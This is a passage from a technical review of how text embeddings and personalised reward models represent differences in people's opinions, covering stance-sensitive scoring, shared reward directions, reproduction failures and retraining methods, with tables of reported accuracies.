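The neural network did worse on both tests, probably because it overfitted. The other two variants matched the original on natural data but scored more than seven points lower on hard triplets. This may be because a shared map with a distance guarantees that no statement can score higher than the participant's own comment, while the variants have to learn from votes that people agree with themselves. Blair and colleagues suggest that the inner product may also do worse because it ignores the length of a statement's projected vector, which may reflect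 the statement's quality.

A developer with only natural votes would have had little reason to choose between these three scorers.

The map needs few votes. A participant who agrees with 5 statements and disagrees with 10 produces 50 labelled triplets. With about that many per topic, the map outperformed cosine on the encoder that Blair and colleagues had retrained on hard triplets, which scored 68.6% on natural data. Accuracy levelled off by about 1,000 triplets. But this comparison averages over topics and uses only natural data, so it does not show that 50 triplets are enough to handle reversed wording.

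The projected embeddings also track the strength of people's opinions better. On the two abortion surveys, the rank correlation between similarity and participants' ratings rose from 0.44 to 0.63 and from 0.42 to 0.72. On the survey about chatbot personalisation, it rose only from 0.25 to 0.33. Grouping Remesh participants by the projected embeddings did not produce clearly more like-minded groups than the original embeddings.

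Part of the improvement on natural data may come from memorising which statements are popular. The test participants were new, but the statements may not have been. In one of the abortion surveys, everyone rated the same five statements. It would be useful to compare the model with a scorer that ignores the participant's comment and ranks statements by average rating. Popularity cannot explain the hard-triplet result, because GPT-4o wrote those statements for the test and nobody had voted on them.

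### Which distinctions are outweighed, and which are untested

No scorer can recover a distinction that the embeddings have lost, so the linear map's success on hard triplets means that the embeddings still contain many of the distinctions cosine misses, but other differences outweigh them in the cosine score. A city with this problem should try a new scorer before replacing its encoder.

It is less clear how far this generalises, because the projection results cover only Sentence-T5-XL, the best of the existing encoders on natural data. Using probes, Amayuelas and colleagues found evidence that newer encoders also capture stance, but the passages they tested argued openly for one side.

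The topics were also favourable, because people have argued about abortion, Brexit and the minimum wage in public for years, and the encoder's training text probably included many statements of the main positions. The closest to an exception is the Polis conversation from Bowling Green, Kentucky, which covered local issues. The map scored 72.2% there on natural data, its second-lowest result, and 84.2% on hard triplets. This is some evidence that the method works on less famous disputes, though many local issues, such as housing and traffic, are also common subjects elsewhere.

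More importantly, the votes determined which direction the software looked for. Every hard triplet reverses the participant's stance, so a map that captured only support and opposition could do well on all of them. The results therefore don't show whether the embeddings distinguish "raise it at once" from "raise it over five years". If few comments mention a timetable, or few voters care about one, fitting the map to the votes will do little to preserve that difference. And if nobody has mentioned that a raise might affect people who are paid in meals and lodging, there are no votes to learn it from and no test that would reveal the gap.

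Finer distinctions seem to be harder. When GPT-4o classified the errors of Blair and colleagues' retrained encoder, it attributed 17% of them to subtle differences in values between two statements that both broadly matched the participant's views.

### Why a failed probe is weak evidence of absence

A researcher could write pairs of comments that differ only in their timetable and train a probe to tell them apart. If the probe succeeded on new pairs, that would be good evidence that the encoder represents the difference, but a failure would be much harder to interpret.

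A probe that finds little might be too simple. Using one direction, Freire and colleagues found almost nothing about well-being in many models, but using 300 directions from the same models gave much better results. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a representation contains a lot of information about a property but a given predictor can hardly use it. Elazar and colleagues write that a model cannot use a property if a probe for it performs at chance, but this is true only if the probe can fit everything that the model can.

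A more flexible probe needs more data, so it can perform worse than a simpler one. Blair and colleagues' neural network could represent more functions than their linear map, but it scored 14.6 points lower on hard triplets. A linear probe can also have too little data, especially if the distinction lies along a narrow direction, as the timetable might.

The labels can also limit how well a probe performs. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) used linear probes on the internal activity of language models to predict how people sort situations into ten moral categories. The best model explained 26% of the variance, and 34% for the care and harm category. The models may lack the rest of the information or encode it nonlinearly, but if people disagree about how to categorise a situation, no probe could explain all the variance.

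A researcher can rule out some of these explanations by adding a difference of known size to the vectors and checking whether the probe finds it. Comparing the vectors directly is a better way to show that a distinction is lost. If they are identical, the distinction is gone, as happens when two long submissions differ only beyond the encoder's length limit.

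## Which personal differences a shared set of reward directions can express

Blair and colleagues fitted one map for all participants and used each person's comment to tell them apart. A chatbot company usually has no such comment, only a few choices between answers, so it needs a scorer whose weights vary from person to person. Fifteen choices per user are too few to learn a separate weight for each of 4,096 coordinates, so developers learn a few directions from everyone's choices and fit each person's weights on only those directions.

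### How shared directions limit everyone's score

In most of these systems, a person's score for a text is

r = e(x, y) · Vw

Here e(x, y) is the vector for a prompt x and an answer y, V is a matrix with a few columns, and w is a short list of personal weights. Each column of V is a reward direction, shared by all users. If the vectors of two texts differ by Δ, their scores differ by

(Δ · v₁)w₁ + (Δ · v₂)w₂ + … + (Δ · v_K)w_K

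If Δ is perpendicular to every column of V, each term is zero, and no choice of weights can change that.

Suppose the city's encoder has three coordinates, for stance, timetable and tone, and V has one column for stance, (1, 0, 0), and one for tone, (0, 0, 1). "Raise it at once" is (1, 1, 0) and "raise it over five years" is (1, −1, 0), so Δ is (0, 2, 0). The encoder records the difference in timetable, but V has no column for it, so both terms are zero and the software predicts 50% for every resident. The café owner's prediction would stay the same no matter how many times she voted on timetables.

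A slight overlap can be worse than none. If the stance column were (1, 0.05, 0), the two timetables would differ by 0.1 along it. To predict with 88% confidence that the café owner prefers the slow raise, the software would have to give her a weight of −20. It would then also treat her as an extreme opponent of any raise, with a score gap of 40 between opposing and supporting comments.

If an embedding has 4,096 coordinates and there are eight reward directions, differences along the remaining 4,088 dimensions don't affect anyone's score. Ignoring most of these differences is probably welcome, because it keeps incidental wording from affecting the score. But the people whose choices shaped V determined which differences count, and developers normally keep V fixed when new users arrive.

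Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, proves a related result about learning V. If two candidate versions of V differ only in ways that no user's weights respond to, they predict the same choices, so we can't use votes to distinguish them. Kang shows that the total loss from bad recommendations stays bounded if users' weights together cover every reward direction that could change somebody's best answer. Otherwise, for a broad class of learning methods, the loss grows at least logarithmically. The theorem assumes a fixed set of users, so its guarantee doesn't extend to a new user who cares about something none of them did.

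The number of people matters more than the number of votes. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, bound the gap between a model's average loss on its training data and its average loss across the whole population. With m people casting n votes each, the gap is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

[g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))] / 3m, where g = ln(2/δ)

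W is how much the loss varies within a person's votes, on average, and B is how much the average loss varies between people. More votes per person reduce only the W term. With W = 0.05, B = 0.02 and δ = 0.05:

| People | Votes each | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.057 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.024 |

One vote from each of a thousand people gives a tighter bound than unlimited votes from a hundred people. In practice, one vote per person is too few, because the software also has to estimate each person's weights.

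### What each design fixes in advance

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula above with the frozen vectors of a reward model. It requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so every user's reward function is a blend of the same few reward functions. For a new user, the software keeps V fixed and fits only the weights.

One test of LoRe used simulated users whose preferences were non-negative blends of ten existing reward models. When these preferences were very diverse, LoRe predicted new users' choices with 93.3% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for one reward function shared by everyone. This test suits LoRe unusually well because the simulated users fit its main assumption.

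PAL, by Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), is an ideal-point model. It learns K prototype points and a map into a new space. It places each person at a weighted average of the prototypes, again with non-negative weights that add up to 1, so nobody can be placed outside the region the prototypes enclose. Suppose the map leaves the proposed wage unchanged and the prototypes are at $10 and $15. A resident who wants $20 can be placed no higher than $15, so the software predicts that she prefers $15 to $20. More votes from her will not correct this prediction unless the developers also move the prototypes.

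A second version of PAL lets the ideal point depend on the prompt. This seems sensible for a chatbot, since the same person may want a short answer about train times and a long one about a diagnosis.

Barreto and colleagues let each person's weights be positive or negative. They retrain a language model rather than starting from a frozen encoder. They train it on choices labelled with anonymous rater IDs, so that its outputs become "reward features" on which raters differ, and freeze those features only when a new user arrives. In a simulation where each user either liked or disliked each of 13 properties, such as length or the number of adverbs, the model correctly predicted about 70% of a new user's choices after ten examples.

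PReF, from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), also allows a user's weights to be positive or negative. It chooses questions for a new user based on how uncertain that user's weights still are, and 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 random ones. But every question is about the existing directions, so the procedure cannot detect that one is missing.

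Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who preferred its personalised answers to GPT-4o's unpersonalised ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). PReF's reward directions came from the preferences of simulated users. A language model played these users, using seven pairs of opposite traits, such as liking long or short answers. PReF could therefore represent the volunteers' tastes only in terms of traits the researchers had chosen for the simulated users. Some of those traits were evidently useful, since the volunteers still preferred the personalised answers.

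*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent design, which represents each user as a bell-shaped probability distribution instead of a point. The distribution is wide when the user has made few or inconsistent choices. The software compares it with a distribution for each shared reward function and gives more weight to the functions whose distributions are closer and similar in width. When the weight is spread over reward functions that disagree about which of two answers is better, the prediction moves towards 50%.

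| Design | Personal part | Limits on it | Fixed for a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Blend of reward functions | Non-negative, adds up to 1 | Encoder and directions |
| PAL | Ideal point | Must lie among the prototypes | Encoder, map and prototypes |
| Reward features | Weights on features | None on sign | Features from a retrained model |
| PReF | Weights on base functions | Penalty on large weights | Base functions from a trained model |
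| Variational version | Cloud, converted to a blend | Non-negative, adds up to 1 | Reward functions, their clouds and the user encoder |

### When one person likes what another dislikes

If weights cannot be negative, a model may be unable to represent ordinary disagreement. Suppose V has a single column, for stance, and a supporting comment is 2 units above an opposing one. With a weight of 1, the model predicts an 88% chance that Dana prefers the supporting comment. Someone with the opposite preference needs a weight of −1, which gives 12%. Without negative weights, the lowest possible prediction for that person is 50%, at a weight of 0. LoRe also requires each person's weights to add up to 1, so with only one column, everyone has a weight of 1 and gets the same 88% prediction.

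*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 60 simulated users. Each user liked some of ten concepts and disliked others, and all judged answers from the same pool. With one shared direction, LoRe predicted 50.9% of choices on new prompts, about chance. The paper's own method, which allows negative weights, predicted 89.0%.

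With a second direction, LoRe reached 88.8%, because it could learn one direction for liking something and the opposite direction for disliking it. Restricting weights to be non-negative never requires more than one additional direction. In a plane, for example, non-negative combinations of three arrows at 120° to each other can point anywhere. The restriction therefore matters most when a design has very few directions.

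With a single direction, the only personal trait that affects a prediction is the sign of the user's weight. Sorting the simulated users into two opposed groups was therefore enough to predict 89.0% of their choices, but real people's disagreements are unlikely to fall so neatly into two groups.

### What personal weights add on real data

Reward Basis Decomposition splits each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

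w = w̄ + δ

Setting every δ to zero leaves one reward function for the whole population. The difference in accuracy between this version and the personalised one is what personalisation contributes.

Eldagla and colleagues applied this to two collections of people's choices between chatbot answers, using frozen vectors from a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B. They used 200 English-language users from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 choices each, and 1,029 people from PRISM, with a median of about 15. PRISM's participants come from 75 countries.

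On Community Alignment, the original reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices and the new method about 67%. All of the improvement came from the shared part. The personal deviations lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, less than the spread of 0.19 points between runs. Removing the penalty on the deviations did not help, and neither did restricting the analysis to users with at least 200 choices.

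Treating 60 new users as average users predicted their choices with 66.6% accuracy. Fitting each user's deviation from the average to five choices lowered accuracy to 65.4%. With 50 choices it was 66.1%, still no better than the average-user prediction. On PRISM, a direction fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else.

Other researchers have also found limited benefit from personalisation. Kang calls the record of personalised methods mixed and cites a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues in which models without personalisation often did as well or better. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a whole language model on PRISM, and personalisation raised accuracy only from 60.1%, with one shared reward function, to 61.8%. That gain may not come from personal weights, because it depended on a new training loss. With the ordinary loss, their personalised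 model scored 58.2%.

An average change of zero could still hide gains for a few people. If 10 of the 200 users each gained 10 percentage points and the other 190 each lost half a point to noise, the average would rise by only 0.025 points. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that estimates for smaller groups are less certain, so a breakdown by person would need many more votes to be reliable.

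### A preference planted in the vectors

To check that their method could find personal differences at all, Eldagla and colleagues planted a preference in the PRISM vectors. They chose a direction, removed whatever the real data contained along it, and divided the users into two groups. For one group they moved the preferred answer up along the direction relative to the rejected one, and for the other group they moved it down. They express the strength of the planted preference as a multiple of the median distance between the two answers in a pair. With a random direction, the results were:

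| Strength | Full method (%) | Direction fitted to each person (%) | One direction for everyone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| 0.5 | 82.7 | 87.7 | 57.3 |
| 4 | 82.6 | 89.8 | 53.2 |

So about 15 choices per person are enough to recover a preference of this kind. But even the weakest planted preference, with a strength of 0.5, was very strong. If the differences between answers were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the typical component along any one direction would be 1/64 of the total length, and 0.5 is 32 times that. Real vectors are uneven, so the ratio would be smaller for a direction along which answers vary a lot, but there are no results between 0 and 0.5, where real personal preferences probably lie.

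The test also bypasses the encoder, because the researchers added the preference after the text had become a vector. The test with 60 simulated users has the same limitation. Language models wrote the answers these users judged, but the researchers computed the users' choices from directions in the embedding space. Both tests show that the method can find a strong preference in the vectors, but not whether the encoder dropped a preference that was in the text.

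### A formatting error in earlier results

The published results for LoRe on PRISM had been much more encouraging. Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy for new users with fewer than four examples each, compared with 61.0% for a single shared reward function.

When Eldagla and colleagues tried to reproduce this, they found an error in the released code. It stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so rejected answers reached the encoder with square brackets and quotation marks around them. A scorer could pick the chosen answer by detecting this punctuation, in both the training and test data. All the learned directions converged on this difference. After the correction, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, the same as the original reward model's.

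Eldagla and colleagues write that this error explains the discrepancy with the published figures, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers. The explanation is incomplete, since the faulty code produced 98% and the LoRe paper reported 71%. But Lee and colleagues also failed to reproduce the advantage when they ran LoRe with a different language model. LoRe scored 60.0% on PRISM, and the single shared reward function scored 60.1%. The published 71% should not count as evidence that a few choices can personalise a reward model.

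### Why the directions are hard to name

The columns of V don't have fixed meanings such as "timetable" or "tone", so people can't spot a missing consideration by reading them. A developer can replace V with VR and every w with R⁻¹w, for any invertible matrix R, without changing any prediction. Only the space the columns span and each person's complete direction Vw matter.

Even a complete direction can be poorly determined by the data. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but their scores for held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92. This can happen when the directions differ mainly along dimensions of the embedding space in which the texts vary little.

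Researchers often name a direction by comparing it with "concept directions". To get one for confidence, they have a language model write pairs of answers, one confident and one hesitant, and subtract the average vector of the hesitant answers from that of the confident ones. Eldagla and colleagues did this for six concepts with two different language models, using identical instructions, and measured the cosine similarity between the two resulting directions:

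| Concept | Similarity between the two versions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |

Directions from two halves of the same model's text had similarities of 0.85 to 0.99, so too few examples cannot be the cause of the differences. For repetition, the directions from the two models' text are about 104° apart, although both sets of text looked correct on inspection. A researcher could conclude that people like repetition or that they dislike it, depending on which model wrote the examples.

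The similarities researchers would want to interpret are also small. The shared direction on Community Alignment had a similarity of 0.08 to confidence and 0.06 to helpfulness. Both are larger than chance would produce in 4,096 dimensions, but one of the seven concepts that passed this test, diversity, failed it when the second model wrote the text. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 name PReF's base functions, and labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" closely matched the traits of their simulated users, but real users have no known set of traits to check the labels against.

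### Three explanations for the missing personal differences

The result on PRISM and Community Alignment may arise because people differ little on the answers they were shown. This is plausible for some datasets. Chen and colleagues found that PAL predicted choices between summaries of Reddit posts about equally well with one prototype (59.3%), five (59.7%) or ten (59.5%). The labellers had followed a strict rubric, and the project had kept only those who agreed sufficiently with the researchers. But when Chen and colleagues divided image-generation users into two groups with opposite tastes in colour filters, PAL scored 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a single reward function.

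The answers shown to PRISM's participants may have differed too little in values to reveal much disagreement. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among answers written to reflect different values. Their choices varied widely, while 21 language models nearly always gave secular answers that emphasised self-expression. When a model generated four answers to the same prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. The researchers found that standard training methods could not learn these differences in values from PRISM's answers.

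Some of the variation between people in that survey must be due to chance. Each participant saw about seven prompts for each of the two main value dimensions. If people picked at random among the three value-coded answers, their average scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment to avoid similar answers, by having a model write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". In their tests, this raised the share of answer sets that included a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Personal weights still added nothing on Community Alignment, so similar answers explain the PRISM result better than this one.

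The second explanation is too little data. Suppose a resident picks the slower timetable 60% of the time. In 15 choices, that is 1.5 more than expected from a coin toss, which is within the standard deviation of 1.9. In 225 choices, the excess is 22.5, or three standard deviations. But if only a tenth of those choices involve a timetable, the excess is again within one standard deviation. The lack of any gain among users with over 200 choices is evidence against broad personal leanings, but it doesn't exclude narrow ones. The bound from Barreto and colleagues suggests that 200 people may also be too few to learn the right shared directions.

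The third possibility is that the frozen vectors encode the differences too weakly or not at all. The encoder in this study was a reward model, which developers train to score answers for all users together. If half the users want a fast raise and half want a slow one, the best shared weight on the timetable is zero, so this training doesn't help preserve the distinction. The reward model inherits whatever remains of it from the underlying language model, along with that model's leanings.

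Barreto and colleagues have some evidence that features learned without rater IDs are worse at expressing differences between users than features learned with them. They took a reward model trained without rater IDs and refitted its last layer to each new simulated user. Refitting did not improve the model, while features learned with rater IDs worked well. However, the last layer probably had about 2,000 weights to fit from ten choices, compared with 32 for the reward features, which could account for much of the difference in performance.

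A larger reward model may not capture individual preferences any better. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests individual preferences, a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored between 66% and 75% in three subject areas, and a 20-billion-parameter version scored lower in all three.

These explanations predict different results in experiments that researchers could run:

| Experiment | People differ little on these answers | Too little data | Vectors lack the differences |
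|---|---|---|---|
| Show people the same pairs again later | They disagree with themselves about as often as with others | They agree more with themselves | They agree more with themselves |
| Collect many more choices per person, from more people | No gain | Gain appears | No gain |
| Predict choices from other people's votes on the same pairs, without using the text | No gain | Little gain until there are more votes | Gain appears |

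Researchers can already run a version of the third experiment on Community Alignment, because at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers. PRISM is unsuitable because its participants almost never judged the same answers. Shenfeld and colleagues had to add simulated judgments before they could use it.

Researchers would learn more from a planted preference if they put it in the choices and left the vectors unchanged. They could take real comments about the minimum wage, assign residents to two groups, and record one group as always choosing the faster timetable and the other as always choosing the slower one. If personal weights recovered the two groups from 225 choices each, the encoder would have kept the distinction. If they failed even with thousands of choices, the cause would be the vectors or the scorer's limits, since the disagreement would be certain and the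 data plentiful.

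## Retraining or reweighting an embedding, and the choices this makes

When an embedding represents a distinction too weakly, developers can retrain the encoder on examples of texts that should be close together, or keep the encoder and give some coordinates more weight. Both approaches need examples, and whoever writes them decides which differences between texts will stop mattering.

### How decorrelated preference tuning works

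Blair and colleagues retrained sentence-T5-XL on hard triplets, a method they call decorrelated preference tuning:

1. They gathered 2,000 political and social issues from two debate collections and used GPT-4o-mini to filter out unsuitable ones.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five opinions on each issue, from strongly supportive to strongly opposed.
3. GPT-4o rewrote opinions as a match (same stance, new words) and a distractor (same words, opposite stance), which gave a pool of 10,000 triplets.
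4. They trained the encoder on 750 triplets drawn at random, in 46 steps of 16 triplets each.

For an anchor a, a match p and a distractor n, the loss is

log(1 + e^−(cos(a, p) − cos(a, n)))

They froze the encoder's original weights and trained a small set of added ones, which took less than 20 minutes on one graphics card. With four times as many added weights, accuracy on natural data fell to 63.8%, below the untuned encoder's 65.2%. They think the extra weights had started to overwrite what the encoder already represented. Replacing the loss with a standard contrastive one made almost no difference (68.6% against 68.7%), so the triplets matter more than the choice of loss.

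### Why the loss falls when wording counts for less

Blair and colleagues also prove a theorem about hard triplets. Take a scorer that multiplies the nuisance part of the margin, Δ_T, by a number λ. Its margin is Δ_B + λΔ_T, where Δ_B depends only on the preference subspace. Cosine has λ = 1, and a scorer that ignores nuisance has λ = 0. The average loss is

R(λ) = E[log(1 + e^−(Δ_B + λΔ_T))]

The theorem assumes that if you hold the preference parts of a triplet fixed, the nuisance part averages zero or less, and sometimes strictly less. Then R(λ) is lower than R(1) for every λ from 0 up to 1. The proof has three steps:

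1. The slope of R at λ = 0 is the average of −Δ_T / (1 + e^Δ_B).
2. With the preference parts fixed, Δ_B is constant and Δ_T averages zero or less, so this slope is positive.
3. The loss is convex in λ, so its slope never decreases as λ grows. R therefore rises all the way from 0 to 1.

Dana's toy comment has a preference part of 0.22 and a nuisance part of −0.44:

| λ | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
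| 1 | −0.22 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| −1 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

The loss keeps falling as λ drops below 0, where the scorer starts to penalise shared wording. At λ = −1, an exact copy of Dana's own comment scores −0.78 and the paraphrase scores −0.33, so the software would predict that she prefers the paraphrase to her own words. Blair and colleagues stop training early for this reason. They tried several amounts of training and kept the one that did best on validation data, apparently from the same deliberations. Real votes therefore helped determine how much wording still influenced the scores, even though the training triplets were synthetic.

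The same proof gives the opposite result for natural data if wording there tends to favour the statement people prefer. The slope at λ = 0 is then negative, and the best scorer gives wording some positive weight. The right value of λ depends on the texts the software will score.

The theorem is about changing one number while the embeddings stay fixed, whereas retraining moves the embeddings themselves. Another experiment suggests that retraining does more than reduce the weight on wording. Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 2,000 opinions in four ways and trained on different combinations:

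| Match | Distractor | Natural data (%) | Hard triplets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | Same words | 68.5 | 79.9 |
| Same words | Same words | 66.8 | 78.9 |
| New words | New words | 66.0 | 74.1 |
| Same words | New words | 64.3 | 71.1 |
| Untuned encoder | | 65.2 | 48.3 |

In the fourth row, wording always points to the right answer, the opposite of what the theorem assumes, yet accuracy on hard triplets still rose by almost 23 points. In a separate run with similar triplets and settings chosen to suit them, it rose by only 11 points, to 59.3%, so the size of the effect depends on the settings. Part of the improvement, possibly most of it, must come from something other than a lower weight on wording. The training may make stance a larger part of the embedding.

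### What improved and what got worse

Across five training runs, mean accuracy rose from 65.2% to 68.6% on natural data and from 48.3% to 80.0% on hard triplets. The method also improved other encoders, but by varying amounts. On hard triplets, e5-large-v2 rose from 26.7% to 78.7%, while BGE-large rose only from 6.3% to 32.8% and still picks the reversed statement about two thirds of the time.

The results for single datasets depend on whether you count every comparison equally or every person equally:

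| Dataset | Per comparison, before and after (%) | Per person, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion, first group | 81.1, 81.8 | 78.1, 84.5 |
| Abortion, second group | 70.5, 76.4 | 71.8, 78.0 |
| Chatbot personalisation | 69.7, 65.9 | 65.1, 65.5 |
| Campus protests | 65.8, 67.5 | 63.7, 65.9 |
| Foreign intervention | 61.1, 65.6 | 62.2, 63.3 |
| Right to assemble | 69.9, 69.5 | 69.3, 70.3 |
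| Seattle minimum wage | 60.7, 69.8 | 70.4, 72.9 |
| Bowling Green | 57.6, 65.1 | 61.1, 61.8 |
| Brexit | 56.4, 68.4 | 69.9, 72.0 |
| Canadian electoral reform | 55.5, 62.5 | 50.7, 57.1 |
| Basic income | 69.2, 61.9 | 55.0, 58.0 |

Accuracy rose on all eleven datasets when averaged per person, but fell on three when averaged per comparison. Only five people were tested on basic income, so one person with many comparisons can dominate the per-comparison average. As an invented example, suppose accuracy for one participant, who supplied 80% of the comparisons, fell from 74% to 63%, while accuracy for the other four rose from 50% to 57%. Accuracy per comparison would fall from 69.2% to 61.8%, and accuracy per person would rise from 54.8% to 58.2%. These figures nearly match both results.

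Weighting does not fully explain the chatbot survey. For the per-person analysis, Blair and colleagues also counted how many individual comparisons changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and on this survey the two numbers were practically equal. A fall of 3.8 points over roughly 330 test comparisons would mean about 13 more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The per-person analysis used a single training run, which may have differed from the average. Despite the 3.8-point fall, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and people's ratings rose on the chatbot survey from 0.25 to 0.39. It also rose on the two abortion surveys, from 0.44 to 0.61 and from 0.42 to 0.54.

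Blair and colleagues report that the change in individual comparisons is statistically significant on 10 of the 11 datasets. They do not say whether each change is a gain or a loss, so the change on basic income, one of the ten, may be a loss.

Predictions improved for 51.6% of the 442 people in the test groups, got worse for 31.2% and stayed the same for the rest. The median gain was 0.9 percentage points. Some of these changes are noise, especially for people with few comparisons, but a city that adopted the tuned encoder should expect worse predictions for a substantial minority of residents. It would also get slightly better opinion groups. On the Remesh data, the gap between people's approval rates for comments from their own group and from other groups grew from 5.6 to 6.7 percentage points.

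The tuning was designed to reduce the influence of wording, but when GPT-4o classified 913 of the errors that remained, it attributed 61% of them to surface similarity. It attributed about a fifth to participants' texts that revealed too little.

To find out how much mistakes in the triplets matter, Blair and colleagues swapped the match and the distractor in some of them:

| Triplets swapped | Natural data (%) | Hard triplets (%) |
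|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 80.0 |
| 10% | 68.5 | 77.1 |
| 30% | 67.8 | 64.1 |
| 50% | 65.6 | 48.6 |

A few bad triplets do little harm, but when 50% are bad, the encoder is no better than it was before retraining. This test used only random errors, so it would not reveal the effect of systematic ones. For example, if GPT-4o regularly dropped "over five years" when rewording opinions, the encoder could learn that timetables do not matter.

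### Repairs for negation and stance

Cao leaves the encoder unchanged and reweights its coordinates. The method measures how much each coordinate helps cosine similarity rank a paraphrase above a negation, averages this over the training examples, and gives the coordinate a weight proportional to

e^(a × average contribution)

where a is a setting that controls how uneven the weights are. With 200 training examples, average accuracy on a test that mixes negations with antonyms rose from 59.2% to 73.7%, where guessing would score 33.3%. On simple negations it rose from 77.3% to 81.9%, while the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one point.

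Reweighting stretches the coordinates that separate labelled examples, whereas whitening widens every narrow direction. A city could use the reweighted vectors to predict votes and the original ones for search. Reweighting is limited because it can only stretch or shrink individual coordinates, and stance is usually spread across many of them.

Truong and colleagues retrained an encoder instead, which caused a larger loss. Its average over four negation tests rose from 32.1 to 54.2, but its retrieval score fell from 43.1 to 35.8. Their 248,000 training triplets also contain a choice about certainty, because they treat hedged sentences as matches for unhedged ones. For example, "I will probably go to school" counts as close to "I will go to school". An encoder trained this way should place "the wage should probably rise" near "the wage should rise". That is fine for a yes-or-no vote, but it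 could misrepresent a resident whose support is tentative.

Sparacino and colleagues trained encoders to find arguments for or against a claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the share of results on the right topic but the wrong side fell from 39.7% to 2%. But on one validation set, the share with the right stance on the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. In a deliberation that covers a whole town's problems, such an encoder might match a supporter of a higher minimum wage with a supporter of a new car park.

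They call this "topical collapse" and partly fixed it by adding off-topic examples and synthetic arguments with reversed stances to the training data. On another test, the added data reduced Qwen's off-topic share from 11.7% to 7.8%. It also cut BGE-large's off-topic share from 20.7% to 8.5%, but nearly doubled its wrong-side share, to 23.2%. A smaller encoder like BGE-large may not have the capacity to represent both topic and stance well.

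Encoders that other researchers had trained to separate opposing views did poorly on Blair and colleagues' natural data. StanceAware-SBERT averaged 58.5% and a version of BGE trained to find contradictions averaged 57.2%, both below the untuned sentence-T5-XL. These models are built on different encoders, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stance training. The results by topic are more informative. StanceAware-SBERT scored 68.1% on the Seattle minimum wage, close to the best result there, but 36.4% on the chatbot survey. The contradiction model scored 42.7% on that survey, and these were the two lowest results of any encoder. The survey has only six statements, so the evidence is weak, but this is what you would expect if learning to separate "for" from "against" does not help when people disagree in other ways.

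### An embedding built from left and right

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, go further and choose the meaning of every coordinate. (Their method is unrelated to the PRISM dataset of chatbot choices.) They group news articles by topic and look up each outlet's political rating, from left (−1) to right (1). They keep a topic only if its articles' ratings vary enough. A language model then describes the left and right positions on it, and a second model scores how well an article fits each description. The article's coordinate for that topic is the right score minus the left score, and topics less relevant to the article get a zero.

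A classifier trained on these embeddings identified political lean with 86.1% accuracy on one news collection, compared with 48.4% for a general-purpose encoder. On a second collection it scored 73.5%, compared with 85.7% for a specialised encoder called POLITICS. Sun and colleagues point out that the training data for POLITICS included that collection's test articles.

The value judgments are unusually easy to find because the coordinates are readable. If only left-leaning outlets argue about how fast to raise the minimum wage, all the ratings are −1, their variance is zero, and the method discards the topic. A zero coordinate can mean that an article is neutral or that it is about something else. The labels describe outlets, not individual articles, so the embedding may partly reflect house style. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it may mix up topic and stance, and that they tested it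 only on English-language news from US media.

### Asking the encoder for a stance

The easiest repair is to add an instruction such as "represent the stance". This did not help on Blair and colleagues' deliberation data, where the encoder Stella scored 52.7% with an instruction to find the same stance and values and 52.8% with its standard instruction for sentence similarity. Sun and colleagues gave two other encoders instructions about political bias. On one collection, these encoders scored 47.9% and 50.2%, about the same as the general-purpose encoder without an instruction. On the other, they scored four to five points lower than the general-purpose encoder.

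These are mostly older encoders, but *Your Prompt Should Do More* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) tested about 50 instructions on eight encoders, including several current ones. Relevant instructions usually did well, but irrelevant ones often did just as well. For one of the best encoders, a string of random keystrokes was among the top instructions for finding answers to science questions.

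Their harder test added a paraphrase of each question to the possible answers. An encoder that follows the instruction to find an answer should rank the answer above the paraphrase. On one question-answering test, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked the right passage first 72.4% of the time without the paraphrases and 1.4% of the time with them. When Myntti and colleagues retrained it with such paraphrases as negatives, the second figure rose to 47.0% and the first barely changed. Retraining on the same data without the paraphrases did not help. For translation, two of the eight encoders handled the paraphrases well without any retraining. Instructions can work, then, if the encoder's training data taught it to distinguish what the instruction asks for from text that is merely similar.

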